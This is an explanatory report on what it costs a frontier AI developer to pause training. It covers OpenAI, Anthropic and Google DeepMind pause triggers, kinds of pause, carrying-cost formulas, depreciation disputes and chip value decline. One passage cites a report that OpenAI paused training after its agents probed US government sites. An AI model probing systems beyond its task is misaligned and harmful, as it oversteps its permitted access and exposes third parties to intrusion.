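# What it costs in idle capital to pause a frontier AI training run

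## What a training pause stops and which bills continue

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and spend most of their money on computing capacity. These three have published safety policies describing conditions under which they might hold back a model's development. A developer that pauses training leaves expensive hardware without its intended work but must still pay its lenders, landlords, cloud providers and employees. The cost of idle capital is the part of those payments that buys nothing useful during the pause. The developer may lose more by falling behind a rival or releasing a product late, but estimates of those losses depend on guesses about the market, while most of the idle-capital cost can be calculated from contracts and accounts.

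### Runs, clusters and checkpoints

A training run is a continuous effort to produce or improve a model. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little at a time until the model does better on some measured task. The computation happens on accelerators, chips built for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. One accelerator would take far too long, so developers network thousands of them into a cluster. Each chip handles part of the data or the model, and the chips exchange results before the next step begins. The cluster therefore works almost like a single machine, and engineers who want to remove half of it have to reconfigure the run.

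Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch based on its errors. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, usually automatic, scores the attempts, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Much of the computing in RL is inference, which means running the model without changing it, to generate the attempts. Many tasks also require tools, so the model has to execute code and sometimes has network access.

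That last difference largely determines which stage a safety pause affects. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. A model that is only predicting text has no such access, but someone could still steal its weights, so security concerns apply to both stages.

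A training run can stop and resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, the running totals that the training algorithm carries from step to step, and the run's place in the data. Developers already save checkpoints regularly because hardware in a large cluster fails often, and a crash then destroys only the work done since the last save. Before a planned pause, engineers save a final checkpoint so the model keeps what it has learned. To resume, they spend hours reloading it. They also have to test machines that may have been doing other jobs and, for RL, rebuild the software environments where the model attempts its tasks.

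### What the developers have promised

A pause trigger is a condition in a developer's safety policy, or a decision made under it, that requires training to stop until safeguards are in place. The three companies' current policies differ considerably in how firmly they require such a pause.

OpenAI's wording is the bluntest. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks three kinds of dangerous capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". A High model needs security controls during development and strong safeguards before release. That can delay a launch without stopping a run. A Critical model is one that opens a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

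- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems
- devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal

In the self-improvement category, the Critical threshold is fully automated AI research. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

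Read literally, OpenAI's framework requires a halt to further development only until the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, although elsewhere it also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. It is also unclear how much work counts as "further development". The clause was first tested in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI paused the Astra activities that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described this as slowing development, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI may have already specified the controls by then, or it may have applied the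 clause to each workload separately; the announcement does not explain which. The distinction matters for costs because halting all work on a model idles far more machines than halting only the non-compliant parts.

OpenAI's leadership can also reject the recommendations of the internal Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it rigorously confirms the facts, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, discloses the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. The framework may soon change. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way.

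Anthropic's promise used to be the best known of the three. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied levels of capability to required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* similarly describes a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before the next capability level. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on February 24, 2026, when it replaced the policy with a third version.

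Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, supports the press accounts, with a qualification. The company says its earlier policy bound it to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now calls this a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It instead publishes recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

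Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which limits how long such a pause could last. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Outside these cases, the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", wording that dates from an April 2026 clarification. The headlines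 were right that the unconditional pledge had gone, but Anthropic still has conditions for pausing. They are much harder to meet, and Anthropic judges whether they hold. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

Google DeepMind's policy is the least restrictive on training. The risk acceptance rules in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, do not explicitly require a halt. They set out when a model poses an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment". Once a model crosses one of the company's Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind requires safeguards on its use, such as monitoring, before external release and in some cases before high-risk internal use. It expressly does not require them for further development. Continued training depends only on how well the company protects the weights, but it can accept a lower level of security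 than it recommends if it judges that level adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models no better. The rules therefore imply a stop to training if security falls below the recommended level and Google DeepMind does not judge it adequate.

None of the three companies sets a length for a pause, so a finance department budgeting for one would know roughly what might start it but very little about when it would end.

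### Four things that go by the name of a pause

People use the word "pause" for several quite different decisions, and the bills differ accordingly. (Delaying the release of a finished model is something else again, since it need not stop any training.)

The simplest case is **stopping a run in progress**. Engineers save a checkpoint, and the run's whole cluster becomes available at once, perhaps with a few hours' warning. Nobody has had time to schedule other work for the machines, and the developer will have to pay to restart the run.

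**Postponing a run's start** is usually cheaper than pausing it partway, because there is no checkpoint to reload and the machines can often continue their existing work. The exception is a new cluster that a developer has built or rented for that one run, which sits idle at full cost. OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026.

Stopping one stage of training leaves the others running. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, while smaller-scale training continued. Only the capacity assigned to the paused stage falls idle, and the remaining work may be able to use some of it.

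**Abandoning a run for good** frees the cluster for the next project as soon as there is one, so the idle time may be short, and there is no restart to pay for. The developer loses the computing already put into a model it will never finish, less whatever researchers can learn from its checkpoints. None of the three policies calls for abandoning a run. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to stop in some cases, but only until something has changed.

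Real pauses mix these types. A developer might at the same time interrupt one run, hold back another and leave pretraining alone, and its announcement may not include the number of machines each decision affected.

### Which bills continue

Suppose a woman leases a car. She paid $3,000 down, owes $400 a month for another two years, and spends $120 a month on fuel. Then she breaks her leg and cannot drive for a month.

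The down payment is a sunk cost, because she cannot get it back. This month's $400 is in practice just as fixed, because she signed a lease she can't cancel now. The fuel is an avoidable cost, since she buys none if she doesn't drive. Suppose a neighbour offers to pay her $250 to use the car for the month and to buy his own fuel. If she leaves the car in the garage, that $250 is her opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative she gave up. If she accepts, she recovers $250 of the $400 and is $150 out of pocket for the month she doesn't drive.

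The price of chips a developer has already bought is sunk, apart from their resale value, and accountants spread that price over the chips' useful life as depreciation. During a pause, the developer still owes interest on the loans that paid for the chips, and rent under any take-or-pay contract, which obliges the buyer to pay for a set amount of capacity even if it goes unused. Its electricity bill falls, because a stopped accelerator draws much less power. The developer can also redeploy paused machines or staff to other useful work, such as serving customers or safety research.

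What capacity costs per day whether or not anyone uses it is its carrying cost. For owned machines this consists of depreciation, financing and upkeep, and for hired ones it is the rent. The gross idle cost of a pause is the carrying cost of the capacity it stops, on the assumption that this capacity does nothing else. The net idle cost subtracts what redeployment recovers and adds idle staff and the restart:

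**net daily cost = s × C × (1 − v) + W + R/T**

- *C* is the daily carrying cost of all the developer's capacity.
- *s* is the share of that capacity which the pause stops.
- *v* is the fraction of the stopped share's cost that redeployment recovers, from 0 if the machines sit dark to 1 if other work covers their whole cost.
- *W* is the daily pay of staff left without useful work.
- *R* is the one-off cost of restarting.
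- *T* is the length of the pause in days.

Some invented numbers show how it behaves. Take a developer whose capacity costs $10 million a day, and a 14-day pause that stops 30% of it. The gross idle cost is $3 million a day. If other work recovers half of that, $1.5 million remains. Add $200,000 a day for idle staff and a restart costing $2.8 million, which over 14 days also comes to $200,000 a day, and the net cost is $1.9 million a day, or $26.6 million in all. Had the machines found no other work, it would have been $3.4 million a day. A two-day pause with everything else unchanged costs $3.1 million a day, because the restart now falls on two days, though the total drops to $6.2 million. (Everything else probably would change. It is hard to find new work for a cluster in two days, so *v* would likely be lower.)

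*C* excludes the cost of power that a stopped machine doesn't draw, because the developer avoids paying for it. It includes the cost of the small amount of power an idle machine still uses, and any charge for reserved power that is owed regardless of use. If redeployed machines draw power for their new job, that cost reduces the value recovered, so *v* should be net of it.

The formula also excludes the cost of the safeguards themselves. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. This expense begins when the safeguards are introduced and continues after training resumes.

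## Three views of what a pause costs

In late September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). That month, Dean Lee estimated that depreciation alone on 50,000 idle accelerators, priced at $35,000 each, costs between $1.3 million and $1.5 million a day.

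Other people's estimates of the added cost of a pause range from close to zero to a guess of $2 billion a day. They differ partly because people disagree about some of the facts, but mostly because people are counting different things. On the full-cost view, the developer loses the cluster's entire carrying cost every day it sits idle. On the sunk-cost view, the pause itself adds little, because the developer has already spent or promised that money and scarce machines are soon put to other work. On the lost-time view, these sums are minor compared with the developer's main loss, which is its place in the race and the company value that depends on it.

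### The full-cost view

Lee's sum is easy to redo. The chips cost 50,000 × $35,000, or $1.75 billion. Straight-line depreciation spreads that evenly over their useful life, so the daily charge depends on how long the owner expects them to last:

- $1.60 million a day over three years
- $1.20 million a day over four years
- $0.80 million a day over six years

Lee's range corresponds to a chip life of about 3.2 to 3.7 years, or to a three-year life if the owner could then sell the chips for 6% to 19% of what they cost. An accountant who assumed a life of six years instead of three would calculate half the cost for the same machines.

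The estimate omits several costs that would raise it. If $35,000 buys only the accelerator, it leaves out the rest of the server, the network that connects the chips, and the building with its power and cooling equipment. It also excludes upkeep, idle staff, the restart, and the cost of capital, which is the return lenders and shareholders want on $1.75 billion whether or not the chips are running. However, the estimate assumes that all 50,000 chips are completely idle, and any useful work they did would lower the net cost. The cluster size is also a round number, and the cost scales with it. Idling 200,000 chips at the same price would cost $5.2 million to $6 million a day.

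Rental prices provide a rough check on Lee's figure, which works out to $1.08 to $1.25 per chip per hour. In estimating OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing, the research group Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H100, then one of Nvidia's main AI chips, around a general market price of $2. At $2 an hour, 50,000 chips rent for $2.4 million a day. That price has to cover the landlord's building, financing, electricity and profit as well as the chip, so it is plausible that depreciation alone would be a little over half of it. Those are 2024 prices for an older chip, and a stopped machine saves most of its electricity, so $2.4 million is only a rough indication of the fuller cost for Lee's cluster.

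The best reason to charge all of this to the pause is that AI chips age quickly. Much better chips will be available three years after a chip is bought, so a day of work lost now is worth far more than a day added at the end of the chip's life. Another reason is that a safety pause may leave engineers very little time to find other work for a cluster they set up to run one job. The assumption that the machines do nothing may therefore be close to the truth for at least the first few days.

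Long contracts strengthen the case. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay about Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, points out that Anthropic has publicly promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over a decade on cloud services and chips. Spread evenly, that is about $27 million a day, nearly twenty times Lee's figure. The essay argues that because Anthropic has promised so much, any interruption would fall on "a balance sheet with no slack". But those commitments also pay for serving customers, so a training pause would strand only part of the capacity. The $27 million is an estimate of what a developer might owe on an ordinary day and doesn't measure how much of that a pause would waste.

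### The sunk-cost view

People who think a pause is cheap can accept every number above, but they count only the costs that the pause changes. The developer would owe the same interest and rent this month if training had gone ahead, so the only immediate change in its payments is a smaller electricity bill.

Holders of this view expect the machines to do other work during a pause, and their argument would be weak if the machines sat idle. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that when OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer of 2026, it also "shifted resources towards safety". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company ran smaller training jobs and evaluations during the pause to test its safeguards. Neither account puts a value on the replacement work, but they make it seem unlikely that all the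 capacity OpenAI had set aside for frontier training sat idle.

A developer could also use the idle chips to serve customers. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging frontier developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. Chip industry sources still expected worldwide demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising, according to Liu (2026), in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. A Chinese-language article five days later, DIGITIMES's *模型訓練放緩聲浪難擋AI推論需求衝高 算力戰場轉向電力瓶頸* (2026), says in its headline that calls for slower training will not hold back the surge in demand for inference, and that electricity is becoming the bottleneck. If so, a developer that stops training has chips and a power connection that are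 badly needed for other work. But people in the chip industry have an interest in predicting strong demand, and strong demand over the coming year doesn't guarantee that a particular cluster, networked for training, will have customers to serve within days.

At least one company is trying to make that quicker. Mithril, which runs a marketplace for computing capacity, sells reservations that a customer can interrupt. BriefGlance's *Mithril Aims to Recoup Billions in Wasted AI Compute Power* reports that when a customer pauses a training job, Mithril's system saves a checkpoint, wipes the chips and offers them to other buyers. The customer earns credits for each hour that someone else uses them. Mithril's founder, Jared Quincy Davis, complains that the industry "has always treated idle compute as a sunk cost". This is the vendor's description of its own product, and even by that account the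 recovery is partial, since the chips resell at a lower, variable rate and the customer is repaid in computing credits. Still, it shows that a reservation can keep some value after the job stops.

Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, also for DIGITIMES, suggests that a coordinated slowdown could even ease the strain on developers' finances. Developers have to fund successive research cycles while securing enough infrastructure to meet rapidly growing customer demand. Presumably, if every developer stretched out its research programme, each could delay buying its next training cluster without falling behind, and could use more of its existing machines to earn revenue.

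The relief comes mostly from money that developers have not yet committed, so it would do little to reduce the bills for clusters they already own or rent. It also depends on rivals slowing down. A company that paused alone could save on its next cluster, but it would lose its lead.

Hsiao cautions that public evidence does not establish that cost pressure motivated the latest appeals for a slowdown. Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) is less careful and takes the opposite view in its headline. The motive makes little difference to the cost of a pause. Any saving would offset the cost just as much if the company had paused purely out of fear, and a company that paused to save money might not save any.

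### The lost-time view

In June 2026, while criticising US government limits on access to frontier models, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that developers recover a significant part of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window", he wrote, in a passage reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Suppose the window is four months, or about 17 weeks, and earnings are even across it. If rivals' release dates don't change, a week's delay costs 6% of what the model would have earned in that window.

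Ball was writing about access to models that already exist. A training pause leaves existing products on sale, so revenue continues as before, and the developer loses revenue only months later, when its next model is late, unless it has made up the time by then. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites Anthropic's reported projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for a single quarter in mid-2026, or roughly $120 million a day, none of which would stop on the first day of a training pause.

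The value investors put on the company could fall much sooner, because it rests on expectations. In May 2026 they valued Anthropic at $965 billion. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites arithmetic from the data firm PitchBook that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify such a price. The essay concludes that the valuation depends entirely on growth, and that a pause would be "a hole in the thesis".

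Competition makes this worse for a developer that stops alone. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Yet Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing it instead.

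The $2 billion a day figure comes from AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa's comment on a fictional news report from April 2026, in which Anthropic announces that it will stop training new models. Kwa found the story implausible and sketched a version he thought more realistic. In it, Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that its best model is dangerous and that the next will probably be worse. It holds back the finished model, stops before completing the next one, and is soon losing "perhaps $2 billion/day of valuation".

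Kwa's figure of $2 billion a day is a guess about a hypothetical pause, and Kwa gave no calculation for it. Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion that February, so the company would lose about half a percent of that value each day and nearly a third over two months. Against the May valuation, the two-month loss would be about 12%. Falls of that size are conceivable for a company priced on its growth, but this arithmetic doesn't show that a pause would cause them.

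Kwa's figure is roughly 1,300 to 1,500 times Lee's, but the comparison makes the lost-time view look stronger than it is. Kwa's scenario includes a withheld release as well as interrupted training, and the machines aren't idle for long, because the company redoes part of the model's training, tries new safety methods and trains a different model. More importantly, a fall in valuation is a paper loss for shareholders, not an expense the company pays, and shareholders may recover some of it when training resumes. Adding the fall to the cost of idle machines would also count some spending twice, because the share price already reflects what investors expect the company to spend.

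A lower valuation becomes a cash problem when a developer depends on selling new shares to pay for its computing. Kwa thought that in the original story Anthropic's safety research would more or less collapse, because the company could no longer afford the computing power.

Some evidence suggests that investors don't always punish restraint. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and lost a $200 million contract, but its valuation still rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers could see this refusal and were willing to pay for a company they trusted, whereas almost nobody outside a company can see its decisions about training. That may be right, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast over those months, and the refusal may have contributed little to the rise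 in valuation. The refusal also concerned how customers used existing models, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react if the company stopped building new ones.

The lost-time view also depends more than the other two on what rivals do. If every frontier developer paused for the same month, none would fall behind the others, and the models already on sale would stay at the frontier for longer. The machines would still sit idle, and they might be harder to rent out because several companies would be offering spare clusters at once. A coordinated pause could therefore reduce the loss from delay while increasing the cost of idle capital.

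### Testing the sunk-cost argument

The sunk-cost view is right about the accounts. Accountants charge the same depreciation whether a chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing, so a two-week pause doesn't change the depreciation on a developer's books. Lee's figure of $1.3 million to $1.5 million a day is therefore not extra spending caused by a pause.

The pause still has a cost, because each idle day uses up a day of the chip's short working life. Idling may spare the chip some wear, but the chip becomes obsolete whether or not it is used. If an hour on today's chip will be worth a fifth as much in four years, an owner who gained a full extra day of use then for each idle day now would recover only 20% of the cost of idling.

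The woman with the leased car owed $400 whether or not she broke her leg, but the injury still lost her a month of driving. That month was presumably worth at least $400 to her after fuel costs, since she signed the lease.

So the real daily loss is the value of the training that didn't happen, less the value of the best other thing the machines could do. Call these *V*<sub>T</sub> and *V*<sub>A</sub>, both after electricity and other running costs, and let *K* be the daily carrying cost of the stopped capacity (*s* × *C* in the earlier formula). Then:

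**V<sub>T</sub> − V<sub>A</sub> = (V<sub>T</sub> − K) + (K − V<sub>A</sub>)**

The equation adds and subtracts *K* to separate two losses that people tend to treat as one. *K* − *V*<sub>A</sub> is the net idle cost before staff and restart costs, assuming the developer puts the machines to that other work. *V*<sub>T</sub> − *K* is the value of training beyond the cost of its machines, which includes any loss from losing a lead or releasing a product late.

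In a hypothetical example, a cluster has a carrying cost of $2 million a day. Training on it was worth $5 million a day, and using it to serve customers during the pause brings in $1.5 million a day. The developer loses $3.5 million a day, of which $0.5 million is idle capital and $3 million is delay. Someone who takes the full-cost view would report $2 million, while someone who looks only for new spending would report nothing. If the cluster sat unused, the loss would be $5 million a day, including $2 million in idle capital.

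Carrying cost alone correctly measures the cost of a pause when the machines have no other use and a day of training is worth exactly what the machines cost for that day. The second condition would roughly hold for a developer that could hire as much capacity as it liked at a price close to carrying cost, because it would keep hiring until another day of capacity was worth no more than the price. Such a developer could also make up a lost day later by hiring extra machines at the same rate, provided the delay did not hurt it in the market.

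In a shortage, carrying cost can understate what a lost day is worth, because a developer that can't get more chips may value each day on the ones it has at several times that cost. In a glut, if rents have collapsed since the developer bought its cluster, the purchase price overstates the value of a lost day, because the developer could rent a replacement day cheaply.

The cost of a pause also depends on how many machines it covers. A sensible developer already divides its machines so that the last one assigned to training would be worth about as much serving customers. Moving that machine across for a week costs almost nothing, assuming it can do both jobs. Moving 100,000 machines costs more per machine, because the most valuable training stops too and each extra machine serving customers earns less than the one before. The sunk-cost view therefore becomes less convincing as a pause covers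 more of a developer's capacity.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, and all of them can in principle be answered with numbers:

- How large is the carrying cost? Lee's figure covers the accelerators alone, and the choice of useful life can halve it. Financing, buildings and upkeep all add to it.
- Who owes it? An owner bears the depreciation. A developer that rents owes whatever its contract requires, and if it can hand the capacity back, the loss passes to the cloud provider.
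- How much capacity stops? Lee's sum idles a whole cluster of 50,000 chips, whereas a partial pause like OpenAI's in the summer may stop much less of a developer's capacity than the word suggests.
- How much of the stopped capacity finds other work, how soon, and what is that work worth? The full-cost view needs the answer to be close to none, and the sunk-cost view needs it to be most of it.
- How long does the pause last? In the first days there may be little time to find the machines another job. Over several months a developer can reassign them, rent them out or let contracts lapse, but each further month also gives its rivals time to pull ahead.

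## What an idle cluster costs its owner each day

Dean Lee's estimate covers only the depreciation of accelerators. The owner's full cost is easiest to work out per gigawatt of capacity, because builders and analysts now quote data centre costs that way. At 2026 prices, an idle gigawatt of servers costs its owner roughly $22 million to $27 million a day, averaged over the life of the equipment, if the chips last a little over five years. If the chips were worthless after three years, it would cost $35 million to $38 million a day.

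### What a gigawatt costs to build

Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of that, $30 billion is for IT hardware (the chips, the rest of the servers and the network), and $14 billion is for land, construction, and electrical and cooling equipment. The cost per gigawatt of *total* power entering the site is closer to $30 billion, because overheads use some of that power. The term "gigawatt data centre" may refer to either measure. The figures below are per gigawatt of server power.

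Other estimates are similar. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article, cites analyst Stacy Rasgon's calculation that chip foundries receive $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5% to 3% of the total cost. That implies a total of $37 billion to $44 billion for a site using GB200 systems, a recent Nvidia generation. For the next generation, Vera Rubin, Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes an estimate of up to $47 billion to Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. Foxconn assumes 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion, plus nearly $15 billion for everything else. Morgan Stanley's analysts estimate closer to $8 million per rack, which would lower the total to about $43 billion.

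*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study of models trained up to 2023, found that accelerators averaged 44% of the combined hardware and energy cost of a training run. The rest of the server took 29% and the network linking the cluster 17%, so accelerators made up just under half of the hardware cost. If Lee's $35,000 bought only the chip, counting the rest of the hardware would roughly double Lee's figure, before any building or financing costs.

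### Depreciation and the dispute over useful life

Accountants subtract an asset's expected resale value from its cost and spread the rest over its useful life. For $30 billion of IT hardware with no expected resale value, this depreciation is $13.7 million a day over six years, $16.4 million over five and $27.4 million over three. Choosing a different useful life changes only how quickly the owner deducts the cost from reported profit.

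*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the depreciation lives that five large owners use in their latest annual reports. The final column applies each life to the same $30 billion.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Depreciation on $30 billion, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated in its 2026 report | $13.7 million at six years |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated in its 2025 report | $13.7 million |
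| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some equipment | Cut some equipment from 6 to 5 years in January 2025 | $13.7 million to $16.4 million |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025 | $14.9 million to $16.4 million |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 years in January 2023 | $13.7 million |

(CoreWeave specializes in renting out AI computing.) None of these companies reports AI chips separately from its other servers and network equipment, so the useful life each applies to a frontier training cluster could be anywhere in its range.

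According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon raised the estimated useful life of its servers from four years to five in 2022, citing improvements in hardware, software and data centre design, and to six in 2024. Those changes cut depreciation by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion respectively in their first years. In January 2025 Amazon returned some of its servers and network equipment to five years because of the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. That added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year.

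In the same month, Meta, which buys similar machines, did the opposite and lengthened the useful life of most of its equipment. It had already moved from a range of four to five years in 2023 to five in 2024, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta told investors to expect the latest change to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, and the final reduction was $2.92 billion.

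Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks the assumed lives are too long and that the companies benefit from the error. In late 2025 he called understating depreciation in this way "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", and estimated that the largest cloud companies would understate it by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That averages about $160 million a day. The figure measures the effect on reported profit, so the companies would not spend an extra $160 million a day if Burry were right.

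The companies reply that old chips keep earning money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026). NVIDIA makes the same case in *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*. Its A100 chip, introduced in 2020, is still used commercially for training and inference, and customers are signing multi-year contracts that would take it towards a decade of service. NVIDIA sells the chips, so it has an interest in persuading buyers and lenders that they last.

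The physical evidence supports the companies. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that the big cloud providers retired three older Nvidia chips about seven, eight and nine years after launch, and never because the chips had stopped working. Zeoli also corrects an often-repeated failure rate of 9% a year, which people derived from interruptions to a Meta training run. Most of those interruptions didn't require a new card. At the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only 146 days of data, but the true rate would have to be many times higher for wear to limit a chip's life.

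Obsolescence is a better argument for depreciating chips over a short life. A chip can run well for nine years but earn most of its money in the first three, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Zeoli thinks this happens, and that no large cloud company's depreciation schedule reflects it.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded by the accusation of fraud. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the period a particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different replacement plans can honestly report different lives. A company that sells its machines after three years should subtract the expected sale price from their cost before depreciating them, which narrows the gap between the annual charges for short and long lives. A company that chooses too long a life eventually has to explain a loss. Amazon took about $920 million in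 accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early, around the time it shortened its useful lives. Cooper puts more of the blame on US accounting rules, which don't require companies to depreciate the major parts of a larger asset separately, each over its own life. As a result, early charges on AI infrastructure may well be too low even if every estimate is reasonable.

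Cooper's point about resale makes a large difference to the daily cost. If an owner keeps the $30 billion of hardware for only three years but can then sell it for 38% of its purchase price, straight-line depreciation would be $17.0 million a day, almost the same as for an owner who keeps it five years and gets nothing. Assuming a three-year life with no resale value is therefore pessimistic in two ways, and the second assumption looks hard to defend while six-year-old chips still have customers.

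If a developer postpones a run and leaves the new cluster built for it out of service, its accounts may also show no depreciation on those machines, because companies start depreciating equipment when they put it into service. The machines are still getting older, and somebody is still financing them. Alphabet had $78.6 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of 2025, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to accounts reproduced by edgar.tools (2026).

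### The fall in a chip's market value

Depreciation in the accounts doesn't track a chip's resale price. Rajgopal distinguishes a chip's book value from what it earns inside the company, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing power would cost today. For an owner deciding what to do with paused machines, what the chips earn inside the company and what a buyer would pay for them matter far more than their book value.

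Cottier and colleagues built their estimates around falling value. Their method starts from what the chips, servers and network cost, and assumes that hardware loses value at the rate at which new GPUs improve in performance per dollar. That was 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a machine is worth 10<sup>−0.14</sup>, or 72%, of its purchase price after one year, 38% after three and 20% after five. The cost of a training run is the value that disappears while it is running:

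**hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10**

The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so new hardware initially loses value at a rate of 32% a year. The loss over the first year is 28%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity. By this method, GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

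The same formula gives the cost of an idle day. If GPT-4's hardware had sat idle when new, it would have lost about $0.7 million in value a day. The $30 billion of IT hardware in a new one-gigawatt cluster would lose $26.5 million a day at first and $10.1 million a day after three years. These losses are larger than five-year straight-line depreciation for the first year and a half, and smaller afterwards. Frontier training generally uses new hardware, so if values do fall this way, accounts based on straight-line depreciation understate the value lost during a pause.

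Recent GPU rental prices have held roughly steady or risen. NVIDIA reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The median on-demand price rose from roughly $2.00 to $2.70 between October 2025 and June 2026. On its *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, CoreWeave said its average H100 price ended 2025 within 10% of where it started, while its average price for the older A100 rose. It attributed the demand largely to inference. Both companies profit from the belief that chips hold their value, but the prices are specific enough for rivals and customers to challenge.

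A chip's resale value can also move differently from its rent. Ignoring interest, a chip that will earn $10,000 a year for five more years is worth $50,000. A year later, with four years left and the same rent, it is worth $40,000. But if rents have risen by 35% and stay there, it is worth $54,000, more than it was a year earlier. Something like this may have happened to some H100s in 2026. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips change hands and that their prices swing with shortages and gluts, so a sale price at any one moment is weak evidence about the next four years.

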